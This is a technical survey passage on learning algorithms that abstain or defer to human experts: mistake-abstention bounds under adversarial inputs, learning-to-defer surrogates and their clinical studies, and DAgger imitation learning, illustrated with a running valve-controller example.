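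*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the best possible tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions for any class. It extends the mistake tree behind the Littlestone dimension so that the learner can also abstain at each node, and the adversary then picks the branch that is worst for the learner. The resulting dimension is the number of rounds on which an adversary can force a deterministic learner to abstain or err when the learner may make at most k mistakes. For n thresholds, it is the largest t for which there are at most n ways to choose k+1 or fewer items from t.

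The table below applies the two results to the 1,000 thresholds. The last column counts a mistake as 1 unit and a query as 0.05, as for the recoverable valve.

| Mistakes allowed | Query limit from Sayedi and colleagues | Queries plus mistakes, exact worst case from Zhang and Chaudhuri | Highest cost on the recoverable valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 | 49.95 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 | 2.80 |
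| 3 | 22 | 12 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 | 9.00 |

Allowing a first mistake saves more than 950 queries, while allowing a second saves fewer than 30 more. The controller should allow itself two mistakes on the recoverable valve but none on the all-fatal valve, because saving 47 units cannot justify the risk of losing 10,000.

No such trade-off exists for some classes. Suppose the operator opens the valve at all but one of infinitely many pressures. A controller allowed one mistake can always guess "open" and never query, but one allowed no mistakes must query without limit. For thresholds over a continuous range, an adversary can force unlimited queries for any finite number of allowed mistakes.

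Zhang and Chaudhuri also studied slight failures of realizability. Suppose the controller knows θ exactly, but the operator may depart from the threshold at a single pressure unknown to the controller. The class contains only one rule, yet no finite number of queries can guarantee zero mistakes, because every new pressure might be the exception. More generally, if the true labels can differ from the best rule on up to l inputs, a learner cannot guarantee fewer than l mistakes with a finite number of abstentions. Randomizing the answers doesn't help. If the controller accepts two mistakes and the operator makes one exception, Zhang and Chaudhuri's upper bound on the total number of queries and mistakes is 257 for 1,000 candidate rules.

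Computing time is another obstacle, since a class may contain far too many rules to list. Sayedi and colleagues give fast algorithms for some structured classes. In one example, an alarm should sound if any relevant sensor is on, but the learner doesn't know which of the n sensors are relevant. The learner answers "yes" if a sensor known to be relevant is on, and "no" if every sensor that is on is known to be irrelevant. Otherwise it asks for the answer when exactly one undecided sensor is on, and answers "yes" when two or more are. Each query settles one sensor, and each mistake shows that at least two undecided sensors are irrelevant. The learner therefore makes at most n/2 mistakes, and its mistakes and queries total at most n. A learner that can't ask may have to make n mistakes.

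### Ordinary inputs with hostile ones mixed in

Assuming that an adversary picks every input is pessimistic for most applications. In the model of Goel and colleagues, ordinary inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner never finds out which inputs were inserted. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty, but mistakes count on every input. The labels always follow the true rule.

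For thresholds, the unanimity rule still makes no mistakes and abstains on at most about 2 log T ordinary inputs, the same 18 or so in 10,000 rounds as without an adversary. Inserted inputs can only narrow the undecided interval, so they do not make the ordinary ones harder. But if each abstention is a query to a mentor, an adversary who can choose pressures with unlimited precision can put one in the undecided interval every round. The operator then has to answer 10,000 queries, even though at most about 18 count as abstentions under the model.

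For intervals, the unanimity rule can again require a query in every round. Goel and colleagues suggest a bolder rule, in which the learner predicts a label if the nearest labelled pressures on both sides share it, and otherwise abstains. When the operator opens the valve only within a single interval, this rule can be wrong only once, because that mistake reveals where the interval is. The number of charged abstentions grows only with log T. A controller facing an operator who always shuts the valve would query only a few dozen times in 10,000 rounds.

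For general classes, Goel and colleagues first assume that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Their algorithm measures the remaining uncertainty by a shattering probability, the chance that the rules in the version space could still give a handful of fresh ordinary inputs every possible combination of labels. For each new input, the learner computes what this probability would become under each of the two labels. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher value.

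A wrong prediction therefore cuts the shattering probability by at least 40%, so repeated mistakes soon make it negligible. The algorithm then starts again with smaller sets of inputs. The learner seldom abstains on an ordinary input, because such an input seldom leaves both values high. For a class of VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues prove at most d² log T expected mistakes and 6d expected abstentions on ordinary inputs. Heinzler later corrected some inaccuracies in their proofs.

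Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (November 2026) removed a factor of d from both figures in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. They add up the shattering probabilities for sets of every size, with weights that grow as powers of a parameter β, so that every mistake reduces the same total by at least a quarter. The algorithm makes at most d log(1+β)/log(4/3) mistakes and, in expectation, at most 2T/β charged abstentions.

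With d = 1 and β = T = 10,000, this comes to 32 mistakes and two abstentions. For thresholds, the unanimity rule makes no mistakes and abstains 18 times, which is better when the valve is fatal. Changing β doesn't let the newer algorithm match that zero, because its limit on mistakes falls below one only if β is less than 1/3, and its limit on abstentions is then more than six times the number of rounds.

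### Learning without knowing what is ordinary

In practice a learner rarely knows the distribution in advance, and it cannot simply estimate the distribution from past inputs when an adversary may have supplied half of them. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, the adversary inserts many copies of an input whose label the learner already knows. The copies add no information about the true rule, but they make up a growing share of the history, so a naive estimate of the remaining uncertainty falls towards zero.

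Goel and colleagues solved the problem for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles, with mistakes and abstentions both of order √T, up to logarithmic and dimension factors. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension, AbstainBoost. It forms many candidate banks of past labelled inputs. For each bank, a weak learner estimates shattering probabilities as if everything in the bank were ordinary. The algorithm has no way to identify which banks are clean, but the collection is large enough to include one that is. AbstainBoost then combines the weak learners into a strong predictor by a form of boosting.

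For any s between 0 and 1/3, AbstainBoost can keep its mistakes to order T^(3s) and its expected charged abstentions to order d² log^(5/3)(T) · T^(1−s). Setting s = 1/4 makes both grow roughly as T^(3/4). The abstention bound is informative only for very long runs. At T = 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and the logarithmic factor is about 40, so the bound is higher than the number of rounds.

The guarantee also requires an oblivious adversary, one who fixes the inserted inputs in advance. An adaptive adversary, who reacts to the learner's answers and the ordinary inputs so far, can interfere with the estimates. Yu and Blanchard extend the result to adaptive adversaries for classes with additional structure, including linear classifiers.

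They also proved that, for some class of VC dimension 1 and any s from 0 to 1, every learner faces an oblivious adversary who forces either T^s/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−s)/2 expected abstentions on ordinary inputs. This left a gap between AbstainBoost's guarantee and the lower bound, which Blanchard and colleagues closed for oblivious adversaries in November. Their algorithm makes on the order of T^s mistakes and, in expectation, on the order of dT^(1−s) abstentions. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor for all classes of dimension d.

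The new algorithm works without estimating the ordinary distribution. It looks for sets of past inputs that could take any combination of labels, given only the labels of the other past inputs. Each set adds a weight to a total, and the learner abstains if the total would stay above three quarters of its current value whichever label the new input had. Copies of an old input don't distort the total. Giving more weight to older inputs removes a logarithmic factor from the bound on abstentions.

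The proof that abstentions are rare uses the random order of the ordinary inputs. Any history has only a limited number of positions where the learner would abstain if that input had come last. An ordinary input is equally likely to occupy any of the ordinary positions, so it becomes less likely to occupy one of these abstention positions as the history grows.

For the lower bound, Blanchard and colleagues use a tree in which the true rule labels the nodes on one hidden path "1" and all other nodes "0". When the inputs are children of a node on the path, the learner cannot determine which child continues it, so any guess may be wrong. The adversary presents several blocks of such inputs, one for each level of the tree, and chooses one block at random to be the ordinary one. The learner cannot tell the blocks apart. If it abstains on all of them, its abstentions on the ordinary block count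 against it, and if it guesses, it makes mistakes throughout.

Even with matching bounds, the number of mistakes is large. With d = 1 and the setting that balances the two kinds of error, the algorithm is proven to make at most about 650 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 6,900 in a million. Blanchard and colleagues motivate the model with speculative execution, in which a processor guesses the outcome of a condition and starts work before the condition resolves. A wrong guess wastes some computation, so a low error rate is the right goal. Goel and colleagues had earlier used the examples of medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where a low error rate may not be enough.

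### Wrong labels and thumbs-down

All these results assume that every label follows a rule in the class. Heinzler took a first step beyond this assumption by studying thresholds with random label errors. The learner then cannot discard a candidate rule because of a single answer.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026), also from November, lets the adversary choose the labels arbitrarily. Its algorithm uses brackets, pairs of rules that enclose the candidate rules between them. In the valve example, a bracket with thresholds 0.59 and 0.61 would answer "open" up to 0.59 and "shut" above 0.61, and abstain in between. The algorithm abstains for an initial block of rounds, then builds a collection of brackets from the inputs it has seen. In each later round it follows a randomly chosen bracket, then lowers the weight of every bracket that gave a wrong answer. It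 rebuilds the collection at regular intervals.

With balanced settings, the abstentions on ordinary inputs and the excess mistakes both grow roughly as T^(2/3). Excess mistakes are those beyond the number that the best single rule in the class would make. If the best threshold disagrees with the operator in 1% of 10,000 rounds, the guarantee allows 100 mistakes in addition to the excess. If the labels follow a rule in the class, abstentions and excess mistakes can both be of order √T, apart from logarithmic and class-dependent factors. The method handles adaptive adversaries and works for linear classifiers and for neural networks with threshold units.

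Feedback can also be incomplete. Yu and Blanchard, Blanchard and colleagues, and Montasser all cover a censored version, in which the learner sees the label only when it answers. This is the reverse of KWIK, where the learner sees the label only when it queries. The censored version suits a system that passes some cases elsewhere and never receives the outcomes.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies language models whose users give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down shows that the answer was wrong but doesn't reveal the right one. The paper's method, ExAUL, chooses a confidence threshold for each question and answers only if the model's confidence reaches it. Suppose the confidence is 0.8, the threshold is 0.6 and the user gives a thumbs-down. Every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed the same answer, so the learner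 can update its estimates for all of them at once. With 1,000 possible thresholds, this improves the regret bound by a factor of about 32 over a method that learns only about the threshold it used.

ExAUL controls the share of wrong answers among those given, even if an adversary chooses the questions. Over T rounds, the number of wrong answers exceeds the number allowed by the target share by at most order √T. A 10% target allows 1,000 errors in 10,000 answers, not counting this excess.

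### Zero mistakes and few mistakes

For a controller that cannot survive its first mistake, the column on mistakes decides which of these methods it can use.

| Method | Inputs | Mistakes | Queries or abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration, Li and colleagues | Any, with a finite class | 0 | At most \|H\|−1 |
| Unanimity on thresholds, Goel and colleagues | Random, with insertions | 0 | About 2 log T on ordinary inputs |
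| Mistake budget, Sayedi and colleagues | Any, with a finite class | At most k | At most (k+1)\|H\|^(1/(k+1)) |
| Known distribution, Blanchard and colleagues | Random, with insertions | Order d log T | At most 2 expected on ordinary inputs |
| Unknown distribution, Blanchard and colleagues | Random, with oblivious insertions | Order T^s | Order dT^(1−s) on ordinary inputs |
| Arbitrary labels, Montasser | Random, with insertions | Best rule's mistakes plus order T^(2/3) | Order T^(2/3) on ordinary inputs |

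The methods that allow mistakes learn from them. A wrong answer shrinks the version space or the uncertainty total, and the proofs bound the number of mistakes by bounding how often that can happen. On the all-fatal valve, the first mistake is fatal, so the learner can't use the information from it.

Better algorithms can't always remove the mistakes. Yu and Blanchard's lower bound with s = 0 shows that, for some class of VC dimension 1, a learner with fewer than 1/32 expected mistakes must expect to abstain on at least T/2 ordinary inputs. If a valve operator followed a rule from this class and every error were fatal, a controller with a better than 97% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds would need about 5,000 queries in the worst case. Those queries would cost 250 units, which is still little compared with the cost of the plant. But the number of queries grows in proportion to the length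 of the run, which is harder to accept when the mentor's attention is scarce.

On the graded valve, a small mistake budget looks more reasonable because the rule for k = 1 answers only when few candidates disagree. With 1,000 thresholds spaced 0.001 apart, at most 31 candidates can be in the minority when it answers, so its one mistake lies within 0.031 of θ and destroys the plant with a probability of at most 3.1%. Early in the run, that risk is still an expected loss of up to 310 units, and taking it saves about 47 units in queries. The rule also requires someone to reveal the right label after a mistake. Otherwise, if the plant survives, the controller keeps the same candidates and can repeat the mistake the next time that pressure comes up.

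## Classifiers that hand cases to a human expert

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every declined input, regardless of who handles it next. Declined inputs often go to a person, who may also make mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a classifier to minimize the errors of the whole system, including the person's, and called this learning to defer.

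*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the loss its usual form. If the model answers, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the model defers, the loss is a penalty f, plus 1 if the mentor is wrong.

For a given input, let e be the probability that the model's best answer is wrong and m the probability that the mentor is wrong. The expected loss is e for answering and m + f for deferring. The choice on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, so the best rule defers whenever e is greater than m + f. If m is the same for every input, this is Chow's rule with a fixed loss of m + f for abstaining, as Madras and colleagues point out.

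### When a doubtful case should stay with the model

Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the kind that lacks pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should classify them itself, even though its confidence is low.

Suppose the fee is 0.05 and the error rates are as follows.

| Type of case | Model errs | Doctor errs | Cost if the model answers 100 cases | Cost if the doctor decides 100 cases |
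|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpigmented | 30% | 40% | 30 | 45 |
| Pigmented | 10% | 2% | 10 | 7 |

A model that defers whenever its chance of error exceeds 20% hands the unpigmented cases to the expert and decides the others itself, at a total cost of 55. The optimal rule does the opposite, at a total cost of 37.

The same rule covers a fallible valve operator. If the operator misjudges 3% of readings and a request costs 0.05 units, the controller of the recoverable valve should defer when its own chance of error is above 8%. On the all-fatal valve, the cost of a request is tiny compared with the value of the plant, so in effect whoever is less likely to err should set the valve. Even then, if the better of the two errs on 3% of readings, the plant lasts about 33 rounds on average, which may not be safe enough.

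The mentor may also have information that the model lacks. A doctor can order further tests, and an operator can hear a pump rattle. The model then has to predict the mentor's accuracy without that information.

### A loss that training can minimize

Neural networks learn in small steps, each of which changes the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss usually gives no such direction, because a tiny change in the parameters doesn't change any decisions and so doesn't change the loss. Training therefore minimizes a surrogate, a smoother function used in place of the deferral loss.

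Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra label. The network gives a score to each ordinary label and one to deferral, and a softmax turns the scores into positive shares q that add up to 1. The system takes the option with the largest share. Without a fee, the surrogate for an example with true label y is

−log q(y) − 1[mentor right] · log q(defer),

where 1[mentor right] is 1 if the mentor labelled the example correctly and 0 otherwise. If the mentor was wrong, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards a large share for the true label. If the mentor was right, the network also gets credit for the share it gives to deferral. To include a fee, a more general version weights each option by how much cheaper it is than the worst option on that example.

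Suppose that at some pressure "open" is right with probability 0.7 and "shut" with probability 0.3, and that the operator is right with probability 0.9. The average surrogate loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these three probabilities, which gives 37% to "open", 16% to "shut" and 47% to deferral, so the controller defers. If the operator were right with probability 0.6, "open" would have the largest share, at 44%, and the controller would open the valve.

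The surrogate thus leads to the optimal decision, provided that training can choose among all possible functions. This property is Bayes consistency: as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the deferral loss approaches its own minimum. An actual network can represent only some class H of functions, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define two guarantees that take this into account:

- An H-consistency bound limits how far a function in H can be from the best deferral loss in H, given how far it is from the best surrogate loss in H. Both sides include a correction for the fact that one function may not be best at every input.
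- Realizable H-consistency applies when some function in H has a deferral loss of zero. Any function in H that minimizes the surrogate must then have a deferral loss of zero too.

Because of the correction terms, an H-consistency bound doesn't imply realizable H-consistency.

### Training the model and the router together

The limits of H matter because a simple model can't do well on every input. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the data come from a large group and a small one, and the mentor is perfect on the large group. The model can only separate labels with a straight line. Training the model alone fits one line to both groups, and that line probably separates the labels in neither. If the model is instead trained together with the router, which determines whether the model or the mentor decides, the router can send the large group to the mentor and the model can fit its line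 to the small one.

Suppose a line separates the small group's labels perfectly and another line separates the two groups. Some combination of model and router then has zero loss, and minimizing a surrogate with realizable H-consistency would find it. Mozannar and other colleagues showed in 2023 that the 2020 surrogate lacks this property. When the model and the mentor are both right, predicting and deferring both have zero loss, but the surrogate is still at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A model of limited capacity can sometimes lower its total surrogate loss by reducing the surrogate on such examples while making real errors on others.

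Joint training of this kind is called single-stage. In two-stage training, the developer trains the classifier first, then freezes it and trains only the router, which treats the classifier as one of the candidates to decide each case. This suits a model that is too large or too closely guarded to retrain. But the frozen model can't specialize in the cases that the mentor finds hard, so in the two-group example it keeps its useless line.

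### Several mentors

With several mentors, the system has to choose whether to ask and whom. Mao and colleagues constructed the first surrogates for this setting with realizable H-consistency. The simplest is linear and, without fees, equals 1 minus the total share of the options that would have been right on the example. It reaches zero when those options together have the entire share, however it is split among them. They also prove Bayes consistency and an H-consistency bound for this version.

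These guarantees apply to functions that minimize the surrogate or come close, and training may not find one. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the linear surrogate gives a very weak training signal when the right options start with small shares. Extending the 2020 surrogate to several mentors causes a different problem, because it adds a term for each mentor who was right. An example that 32 mentors got right has 33 times the weight of one they all got wrong, even if the mentors are nearly identical.

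The paper's own method separately estimates the two quantities in the optimal rule. One part of the network predicts the label, and another predicts, for each mentor, whether that mentor will be right. The router compares the model's confidence with each mentor's estimated accuracy, minus any fee for consulting that mentor.

Montreuil and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using simulated mentors whose knowledge overlapped heavily. They also used CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from human annotators. The figures show the accuracy of the whole system.

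| Method | 8 simulated mentors | 32 simulated mentors | 5 human answers per image | 20 human answers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 91.8% | 91.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 2020 surrogate, extended | 81.5% | 71.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Linear surrogate | 70.3% | 70.3% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% |

With human answers, every method added at least five percentage points to the classifier's accuracy, and the choice of surrogate made little difference. With redundant simulated mentors, the two older surrogates did worse than no deferral. The linear surrogate's own classifier was right only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

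In separate estimation, the part of the loss that trains the classifier doesn't depend on the mentors, so in the two-group example a simple classifier is again fitted to both groups instead of specializing in one. The method works best when the model has enough capacity that it doesn't need to specialize.

### Mentors who receive advice

A mentor's accuracy can also depend on the information they receive. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses a mentor and a source of advice together, before seeing the advice. For example, a fraud detector might buy extra details of a transaction for one analyst but not for another. For each mentor, the optimal rule finds the source, or no source, that gives the lowest total of errors and fees. It then picks the mentor with the lowest total.

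A natural surrogate that multiplies one loss for the choice of mentor by another for the choice of advice can pick the wrong mentor. Suppose that mentor A has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while mentor B has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without advice. With exponential losses, the product surrogate in effect scores each mentor at twice the square root of the product of its two costs, and the lower score wins. A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40, so the router picks B. A's score is higher because it includes the cost of using A with advice, which the router would never do.

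Buying advice from every source for every training example is expensive. Montreuil and colleagues therefore choose one unaided mentor as a reference and estimate how often each other option fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference is wrong on 20% of inputs, and an option fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, the option's overall error rate is 20% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%). The reference's answer is available for every example, so even examples without purchased advice contribute to the estimate.

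### Radiologists and hospital clinicians

Most experiments on deferral simulate the human expert. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) instead used recorded readings by radiologists, who had checked 324 chest X-rays for 14 possible findings, with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into a single mentor.

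The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the unaided composite radiologist 91.9% and the assisted one 92.3%. Ordinary two-stage deferral also reached 92.0%. When the router could also defer to a radiologist with AI guidance, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists decided 38% of cases. A simple network that predicted who would be right did better than the formal deferral surrogate, which reached 94.4% at best.

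A router that received only the name of the finding also scored 97.5%, and adding the image didn't improve the score. This suggests the gain came mostly from knowing which reader was stronger on each finding. The dataset is small, and pooling removes differences between individual radiologists. On two larger sets of X-rays, Sun and colleagues again found an advantage for optional guidance, but they had to simulate the AI and the assisted radiologists.

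Recorded readings also can't show how people react when a system hands them a case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for up to three possible causes. The first three cases came without AI input. For the other six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to do harm.

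The results below cover the predictions that the experimenters marked as potentially harmful. They chose these using the true diagnoses and deliberately included some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
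| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the excess of unneeded treatments but not the excess of missed ones. Compared with no AI, deferral produced a statistically significant rise in missed treatments but no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had.

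This matters for the deferral rule because m should be the mentor's error rate after a deferral. If we take the study's averages at face value, a router trained on unaided decisions would set m at 38% when it is really 45%. The router would then hand over cases on which the model errs 40% of the time, and the system would make more errors.

### Queries that the deferral rate leaves out

The surrogate uses each mentor's answer on every training example, including those that the finished system will handle alone. With 10,000 training examples and three mentors, that is 30,000 answers before the system starts work. If the system then defers 20% of 10,000 cases, it needs another 2,000. Sun and colleagues' router needed readings both with and without AI assistance.

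*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this cost with a method similar to active learning. For each training example, the algorithm picks one mentor at random and queries that mentor with a probability that depends on how much the remaining candidate routers disagree about the mentor's score. Answers that were less likely to be requested get correspondingly more weight, which keeps the estimates unbiased.

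The algorithm makes at most one query per example. In experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. DeSalvo and colleagues prove that when some router fits the data perfectly, the expected number of queries grows roughly as √T for T training examples. They also give a sharper, logarithmic bound for this case. They assume that at least one mentor is right on every example.

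Another way to reduce queries to the particular mentor may be to collect answers from many people instead. Madras and colleagues suggest this, arguing that people's decisions tend to follow common patterns.

All these methods need the true label for each training example as well as the mentor's answer. For an X-ray, a later review may supply the true label. For the valve, the operator's answer has so far been the only source of labels. If that answer counts as the truth, the operator can never be wrong, and the method reduces to Chow's rule. To estimate the operator's errors, someone has to determine the right setting by other means.

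Even then, deferral is an inefficient way to learn a threshold. Training on 5,000 of the operator's answers costs 250 units at 0.05 each, whereas the unanimity rule needs about 18 queries for the entire run if pressures are uniformly random and the operator never errs.

### Deferral on the two valves

For the recoverable valve, the deferral loss equals the income the plant loses, which is one unit per error and 0.05 per request. If the pressures in use resemble those in training, minimizing the average loss is the right goal.

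A loss of 1 per error is far too low for the all-fatal valve. The developer could raise it to 10,000 units, but the guarantees would then be much harder to use. The advice paper by Montreuil and colleagues gives a typical bound for a router that chooses among fixed decision-makers. If no decision has a loss above C and the surrogate loss is within u of its minimum, the average loss is within 2√(Cu) of the optimum. Guaranteeing an average loss within 0.05 units of the optimum requires u to be below about 0.0006 when C is about 1, and below about 0.00000006 when C is 10,000.

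Like a confidence threshold, a router is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. If every pressure in training was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the plant's pressure then rises to 0.9, nothing in the loss makes the router defer.

A router can keep learning while in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where an adversary chooses the inputs and which mentors are available in each round. This covers cases such as doctors working in shifts. The mentors' accuracy may also change over time. The learner finds out only whether the option it chose was right, plus the cost if it deferred. Under assumptions about the class of linear scores, its regret over T rounds grows at most as T^(2/3), or as √T if the scores are sufficiently concentrated.

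This algorithm sometimes picks an option at random to learn about those it wouldn't otherwise choose. If the options are two valve settings and deferring to one operator, a random choice is the wrong setting a third of the time. That does little harm on the recoverable valve, but a single wrong setting on the all-fatal valve destroys the plant. Dang and colleagues measure regret by adding up the losses from separate rounds, which doesn't account for the plant's destruction.

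### Putting the future into the cost

A sequential version of the rule has to include the value of continuing. Let V be the income that the plant can still expect if it survives the current round. On the all-fatal valve, an error loses the current unit and V as well, so the controller should defer when

(e − m)(1 + V) > f.

V depends on who will set the valve later. If an operator who never errs will set it in every later round, V at the start of the run is about 9,500 units after fees. The controller should then defer if its chance of error exceeds the operator's by more than about 0.0005 percentage points, nearly the same margin as under Chow's rule. If the operator instead errs in 0.1% of rounds, V falls to about 950 units, because the plant is unlikely to survive the run anyway. The margin is then ten times as wide.

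V therefore depends on the controller's choices in later rounds, which the controller can compute by working backwards from the last round.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) does this for treatment decisions. At each step, the method compares deferring now with letting the model act now and reconsidering at the next step. Both plans continue with the same mixture of model and mentor. The method uses past records to estimate how patients respond to treatment, and draws many versions of the environment that fit those records. It defers if deferring now is better by more than the fee in a share of these versions that exceeds a safety threshold.

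One test uses a small artificial environment with eight states and 15 steps. Every state gives a reward of 1 except state 6, which gives −5. In states 2, 3 and 4, the model tends to choose actions that make state 6 more likely, although the immediate reward is still 1. When there is no penalty for deferring, a version of the method that considers only the immediate reward defers in state 6, too late to avoid the loss. The full method defers earlier, in states 2, 3 and 4.

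Joshi and colleagues also used a diabetes simulator and the records of 32,960 people with HIV. The table gives the total reward for each method, without subtracting fees, and the share of steps on which it deferred.

| Setting | Model alone | Mentor alone | Case-by-case deferral, 2017 method | Case-by-case deferral, 2020 method | Sequential deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial environment | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 (100%) | 6.4 (47%) | 8.0 (51%) |
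| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 35.4 (33%) | −15.2 (1%) | 36.9 (40%) |
| HIV, first case study | 5.8 | 14.1 | 3.3 (40%) | 3.8 (29%) | 14.8 (34%) |
| HIV, second case study | 3.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 (36%) | 4.7 (42%) | 8.8 (46%) |

Sequential deferral had the highest reward in all four settings, though in the first HIV study its lead over the mentor alone was within the margin of error. In both HIV studies, the case-by-case methods did worse than the mentor alone and deferred about as often as the sequential method. No clinician took part live. The diabetes mentor was a simulated policy, and the HIV mentors were standard therapies.

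The method learns only from records of what the mentor did, which is sensible where experiments on patients would be dangerous. But a careful mentor leaves few records of disasters. If the operator has never opened the valve above θ, the data contain no explosions, and the controller's estimate of that danger comes entirely from its prior assumptions.

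## DAgger: expert labels on the learner's own states

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is limited because a mentor's records cover only the states that the mentor visits. A developer records some of the mentor's trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the mentor's action from the state. The method needs no rewards, model of the environment or further queries. But supervised learning assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in training, and a cloned policy's actions affect its later inputs. If a cloned driving policy drifts towards the edge of the road, the view ahead may resemble nothing in the recordings, because the mentor never drifted that far.

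### How small errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a cloned policy's excess cost over the mentor's can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an episode lasts H steps (H here is a number, not a class of rules) and each step costs between 0 and 1. If the policy disagrees with the mentor on a share ε of the states the mentor visits, its expected total cost exceeds the mentor's by at most H²ε. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which a first error can occur, and the other from the number of later steps it can affect.

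With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01%, the bound is 100, although a policy whose errors had no after-effects would make only 0.1 errors per episode. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one output at a time, using the previous output as its input. In training, the previous output is always correct, and the program errs 0.01% of the time. When it has to rely on its own previous output, it can make about 47 errors in a sequence of 1,000, nearly half the bound.

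On the all-fatal valve, a controller that errs in 0.01% of rounds loses about 48 units on average over 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.1 on the recoverable valve.

### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the learner influence where the mentor gives demonstrations. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

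1. The mentor performs the task, and the program fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The mentor labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

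Each label is a query, but in the basic version the learner takes its own action even when the mentor would have chosen a different one. The label improves later policies but doesn't correct that action.

Optionally, the mentor can choose some of the actions in step 2. At each time step of iteration i, the mentor's action replaces the learner's with probability β_i, which shrinks over training. This stops the poor early policies from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

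Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner steered from a small image of the track. With behaviour cloning, more demonstration laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 iterations of one lap each, or about 15,000 labels.

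In Super Mario Bros., the mentor was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of how to get out. DAgger's policies reached such places during training, received labels for them and learned to escape. They covered about 3,000 of a possible 4,250 or so units of distance per stage, whether the mentor shared control during training (3,030) or not (2,980).

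### Why one of the policies must be good

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning. Each iteration is a round in which the learner commits to a policy. The loss for that round measures how much any given policy disagrees with the mentor on the states that the committed policy reached. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight grows sublinearly with the number of rounds. Fitting each new policy to all the data so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards in every direction.

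A policy's loss in its own round is its disagreement with the mentor on the states it visits. Behaviour cloning does not control this disagreement. If some fixed policy would have an average loss of 0.1% over all the rounds, and the learner's average regret has fallen to 0.05%, then the learner's policies have an average loss of at most 0.15% on their own states. At least one of them therefore has a loss of 0.15% or less.

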